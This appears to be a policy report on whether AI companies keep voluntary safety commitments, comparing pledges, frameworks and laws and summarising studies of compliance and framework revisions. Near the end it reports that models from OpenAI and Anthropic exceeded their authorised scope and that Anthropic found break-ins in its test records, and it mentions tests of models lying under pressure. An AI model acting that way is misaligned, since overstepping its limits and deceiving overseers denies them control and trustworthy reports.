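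Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, which makes a broad override of state laws unlikely. They will also find it hard to pass a strong federal law on their own, because they will have only 56 Senate seats and ending debate usually takes 60. Trump could also veto any bill they passed. For now the state laws remain in place, and New York's takes effect on 1 January.

### From no legal force to full force

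| Instrument | Legal force | Who can act on a breach | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | None of their own | Nobody | None |
| 2026 accord | None of its own | Nobody, apart from political pressure by the White House | None |
| A company's voluntary policy and public claims | Only where they mislead people | FTC, state attorneys general, European consumer authorities | Varies; the FTC usually needs to obtain an order first |
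| EU Code | Optional, but a breach can undermine a signatory's case that it complies with the AI Act | European Commission, through the Act | None for the breach alone |
| Framework published under California's SB 53 | The company must follow it | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| Framework published under New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The company must follow it | New York's attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
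| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Binds every provider of a model with systemic risk | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; the model can also lose access to the market |

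## Whether companies have kept their voluntary commitments

Most of the evidence on whether companies keep the White House pledges of 2023 and the Seoul commitments comes from researchers who compare the promises with what the companies publish. Some ask whether a company did what it promised, and others ask whether the promise required much. A company that breaks a rule in a strict policy may still take more care than a competitor that keeps all of an undemanding one.

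### The White House pledges of 2023

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that accepted the eight pledges. It split the pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators, with wording taken from the pledges. For example, the pledge on weight security became three indicators: whether a company keeps its model weights in a suitably secure environment, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it.

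A company got a point only if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 contained enough evidence. The researchers did not use leaks, press reports or outside analyses. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

| Pledge | What the companies promised | Indicators | Average score |
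|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Attack their models, with outside help, to find dangers such as help with weapons | 3 | 35% |
| Information sharing | Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Weight security | Protect unreleased weights against theft and insiders | 3 | 17% or 23% |
| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses | 2 | 34% |
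| Content provenance | Mark AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish what models can do, their limits and their appropriate uses | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | Study and reduce harms such as bias and loss of privacy | 4 | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Support work on problems such as climate change and cancer, and public education about AI | 3 | 35% |

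On average, companies had evidence for 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest at 13%, but it joined only in July 2024 and so had about five months to publish anything.

Companies scored worst on securing their model weights. Wang and colleagues report an average score of 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The figures differ because Palantir scores zero in their text but full marks in their charts. Ten other companies scored zero. Companies did not do much better on red-teaming, the best-known of the pledges. Only seven had published evidence that they red-teamed their models internally, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their tests covered every danger the pledge lists.

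The average score of 92% for content provenance overstates how well the companies kept that pledge. Eight of the 16 made no audio or image models and got full marks because the pledge required nothing of them. The other eight averaged about 84%, which is still higher than the average for any other pledge.

The overall average also depends on how many indicators the researchers used for each pledge. Public reporting has seven of the 30 indicators, so it accounts for nearly a quarter of a company's score. If all eight pledges counted equally, the average would be 49%.

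### What public evidence cannot show

A score of zero means the researchers found too little public evidence, not that the company broke its commitment. Only the pledge on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company might protect its model weights well and say nothing about it, to avoid helping thieves. But such secrecy can't fully explain the low scores, because for each of the three security indicators, at least one company published enough evidence.

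High scores can also be misleading, because the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even if the company did other things that undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Companies sometimes judged their own compliance more generously than the researchers did. Meta said it had met the pledge on information sharing by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave points only for sharing beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its programme of rewards for people who report security flaws, but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

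The scores also do not show that the pledges changed what companies did. Anthropic got full marks for red-teaming, but it had already described such work in 2022, a year before the pledge. The first seven companies to accept the pledges averaged 69%, while the eight that joined two months later averaged 45%. The first seven may have taken the pledges more seriously, or they may have signed because they already did much of what the pledges required.

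### How much the company frameworks promise

The study of twelve company safety frameworks by Stelling and colleagues measures the strength of promises, not whether companies keep them. Its 65 weighted criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% on one it fully meets. Wording such as "we will" scores higher than "we may consider".

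Anthropic's framework came first, with 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% in the four dimensions:

(26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 4 ≈ 34%

Cohere's framework scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. Anthropic's score of 34% means that its framework contained about a third of what the researchers would expect from a mature industry, not that the company kept a third of its promises. The researchers assessed Anthropic's policy of May 2025, before the company dropped its pledge to pause.

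The scores are low partly because the frameworks were measured against practices that aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop. But a framework that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. For example, G42 has a management committee for AI risk, and Amazon describes its security measures in nearly three pages. Other companies could adopt such provisions without new research. The researchers disclose that their employer, SaferAI, had helped to write G42's framework, which came third.

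Promises and conduct can differ widely, as scores for Meta and Google DeepMind show. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta's framework 21% and Google DeepMind's 20%, with Meta ahead because its framework was more explicit about threats and monitoring. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also considers evidence from outside the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

### A checkable clause and a vague one

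*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares successive versions of the frameworks and reproduces many of the clauses that changed. Until June 2026, xAI's criterion for deploying a system was "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". MASK is a public test of whether a model lies when pressured to, so anyone with access to the model could check whether xAI had kept its promise. But the promise was weak, because a model that lied in 49% of cases would have passed.

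In June, xAI replaced the number with a general statement that the company applies acceptance criteria to each risk, "incorporating a margin of security". The new clause covers more risks and resembles the procedure in the EU Code, so it may lead to better decisions. But it does not specify the criteria or the size of the margin, so outsiders could rarely prove that xAI had broken it.

In an earlier version of its framework, Google DeepMind stated that its safety case for a model "will be updated" through red-teaming and new threat models. The September 2025 version weakened this to "may be updated if deemed necessary", which would allow the company to never update a safety case without breaking its commitment.

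Stelling and colleagues conclude that such wording makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. Outside audits could help, but few frameworks provided for them. G42 promised an annual external audit of compliance. Anthropic promised a review roughly once a year, limited to whether it had followed its procedures. OpenAI did not promise in its framework to have its compliance audited.

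### Who published a framework after Seoul

The easiest Seoul commitment to check is the promise to publish a safety framework by the French summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. Twelve of the 20 signatories have published one. The table combines the dates in Zhu's collection with the scores from the two studies above. Four of the companies did not make the White House pledges.

| Company | First framework | Strength of framework | White House pledges |
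|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | 34% | 80% |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 33% | 83% |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 20% | 77% (Google) |
| Naver | June 2024 | 10% | – |
| Magic | July 2024 | 11% | – |
| Meta | February 2025 | 21% | 67% |
| G42 | February 2025 | 24% | – |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | 18% | 73% |
| Amazon | February 2025 | 18% | 67% |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | 16% | – |
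| Cohere | February 2025 | 8% | 43% |
| Nvidia | February 2025 | 16% | 50% |

Seven of the twelve frameworks came out between 3 and 17 February 2025. Without the deadline, so many companies probably would not have finished within the same two weeks. The timing is therefore better evidence than the White House scores that a voluntary commitment changed behaviour. Nvidia published about a week after the summit, but it had joined the commitments only on 7 February. xAI met the deadline with a draft and published the final version in August.

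Progress then stopped. METR counted twelve published frameworks in March 2025, and Zhu's collection, published in September 2026, contains frameworks from the same twelve companies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found in November that eight signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had still not kept the promise.

According to METR's list, the signatories without a framework included 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices, but METR counts neither as a published framework for severe risks.

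Nineteen months after the deadline, 40% of the signatories had not kept their promise to publish a framework, which required only a document. Some could argue that they do not build frontier models and have nothing to assess, but they could easily have written a short document explaining why their models posed no severe risk. Mistral has also signed the EU Code, so it may have given the AI Office a framework in confidence, but it had promised to publish one.

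### What companies changed afterwards

The Seoul text lets signatories change their approach if they tell the public and give reasons. To test how well companies' explanations match their changes, Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies and compared each change with the company's changelog or announcement.

Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Including the 173 new commitments lowers that share to 48%, but a third of the additions come from a single revision by Meta. Counting changes also cannot show whether a framework became safer overall, because a new promise to publish a summary doesn't make up for a lost promise to withhold a dangerous model.

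The findings on disclosure are more relevant to the Seoul commitments. Companies did not mention 30% of the material changes in the eight revisions that came with some explanation. For another 34%, they named the general subject but not what had changed or in which direction. They did not clearly identify 70% of the commitments they weakened, compared with 52% of those they strengthened.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework, which had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models. The new version left outside evaluation to the company's discretion, and OpenAI did not include this change among the twelve items in its changelog. Meta made a larger change in 2026 and was more open about it. For models with "High" risk, it replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations", and it quoted both phrases in its changelog.

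Companies made some changes without issuing a new version number. In March 2025, for example, Meta replaced its framework with a file that no longer covered models that only match the most advanced ones, although the Seoul definition of frontier AI includes such models. xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions, which is hard to reconcile with the Seoul text's condition on changes.

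Zhu does not accuse companies of deliberately hiding changes, since the people who write changelogs may be proudest of what they added. One weakness of his method is that language models did much of the coding, including all the checks by second coders, and Zhu was the only person who coded the changes. The models often disagreed with him on whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change. They agreed with him much more on the direction of changes, so that finding is more reliable.

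### Reports that came late

In two disputed cases in 2025, companies released a model before publishing a report on its safety. xAI released Grok 4 in July without a model card (also called a system card), although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. It published a model card about six weeks later. Stelling and colleagues add that Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded thresholds in xAI's draft framework, and that the final version, published after the model's release, no longer contained those thresholds. xAI could reply that a draft did not bind it, but it had relied on the same draft to meet the Seoul deadline.

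Google released the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, describing it as experimental, and published a model card about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google in an open letter of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was fulfilling them. The companies that signed the commitments promised transparency but set no deadline for reports on individual models, so both sides could claim to be right. A rule requiring the report on the day the public gets access, whatever the company calls the release, would have settled the dispute.

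Compliance with the EU Code is harder to assess because the AI Office receives the most important documents in confidence and, by November 2026, had not published any findings on whether signatories had kept to the Code.

### The case for voluntary codes

Companies can make a voluntary commitment within days. On 14 September 2026, two days after Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators, Microsoft AI published a draft code of conduct for its models. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), these models must never resist correction or shutdown, expand their scope without authorisation, adopt goals they were not given or hide their reasoning from human auditors. New York's RAISE Act, by contrast, will take effect a year and a half after the legislature voted on it.

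Companies can announce a commitment quickly and still not carry it out, as the eight missing Seoul frameworks show. Microsoft's draft also promises more than any developer can currently guarantee, since models from OpenAI and Anthropic exceeded their authorised scope that same summer. Better evidence that voluntary action can be fast comes from work that companies did without a legal order. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three break-ins, which it disclosed in July, and later a fourth. An inspector would have needed months to get access to those records, but Anthropic could also have chosen not to search them.

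A second argument is that nobody yet knows the best way to manage these risks, so companies should try different methods. The frameworks do contain a variety of useful ideas. On 16 of the 65 criteria in the study by Stelling and colleagues, the best provision came from a company outside the five that lead in model capabilities, though it may be easier to write a strict rule for a model that is unlikely ever to trigger it. But companies have been slow to copy each other's best provisions, as the gap between 18% and 54% shows. Most also publish too little about how their rules worked in practice for anyone to compare the results.

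The most convincing argument for voluntary promises is that they give legislators something to build on. Companies that accepted the White House pledges said they would keep to them until regulation on the same issues came into force. California's law and the EU Code both built on frameworks companies had already written. Without the companies' several years of practice, legislators would have had to guess what such a framework could contain.

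The laws also adopted some weaknesses of the voluntary commitments, such as California's reliance on thresholds that companies write themselves. Zhu also found that companies did not explain their revisions any better after California began requiring them to justify changes in January 2026. They failed to clearly identify 60% of material changes before that date and 67% afterwards. With only three revisions before and five after, the sample is too small to show that the law made things worse, but there is no sign yet that it helped.

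### The case against them

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the accountability of voluntary commitments by frontier developers as "failing". The companies define safety, test whether they meet their own definition and interpret the results. They can also change the commitments unilaterally, and when one company weakens its standards, its competitors have a commercial reason to do the same.

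There is good evidence that competition affects what companies promise. Anthropic cited its rivals' behaviour when it dropped its pledge to pause. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a provision that lets it consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models. Neither change proves that a company released a model it would otherwise have held back. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* acknowledges that several developers have delayed or restricted releases after internal tests, and OpenAI has since shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Companies therefore sometimes hold models back despite competition, but a law that also binds their competitors reduces the competitive disadvantage of doing so, at least in the markets it covers.

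Two points favour letting developers write their own standards: they know their models better than any regulator does, and outsiders can criticise the frameworks they publish. The studies by Stelling and Zhu depend on that openness. But the researchers could find weak clauses only in documents that companies had chosen to publish, and they could not make anyone correct them. Developers' knowledge of their models is a good reason to let them propose standards, but a much weaker reason to let them judge their own compliance.

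The freedom to amend is the hardest feature to judge, because a company can use it to correct a mistake or to escape an inconvenient rule. A fixed threshold can become meaningless as tests improve, and companies would write more cautious promises if they could never revise them. Zhu's proposal would keep this freedom but require companies to disclose every material change to a commitment and whether it made the commitment stronger or weaker. Anthropic already publishes marked-up versions for most of its recent revisions, so the work is manageable, but it did not publish one for its largest revision, in February 2026.
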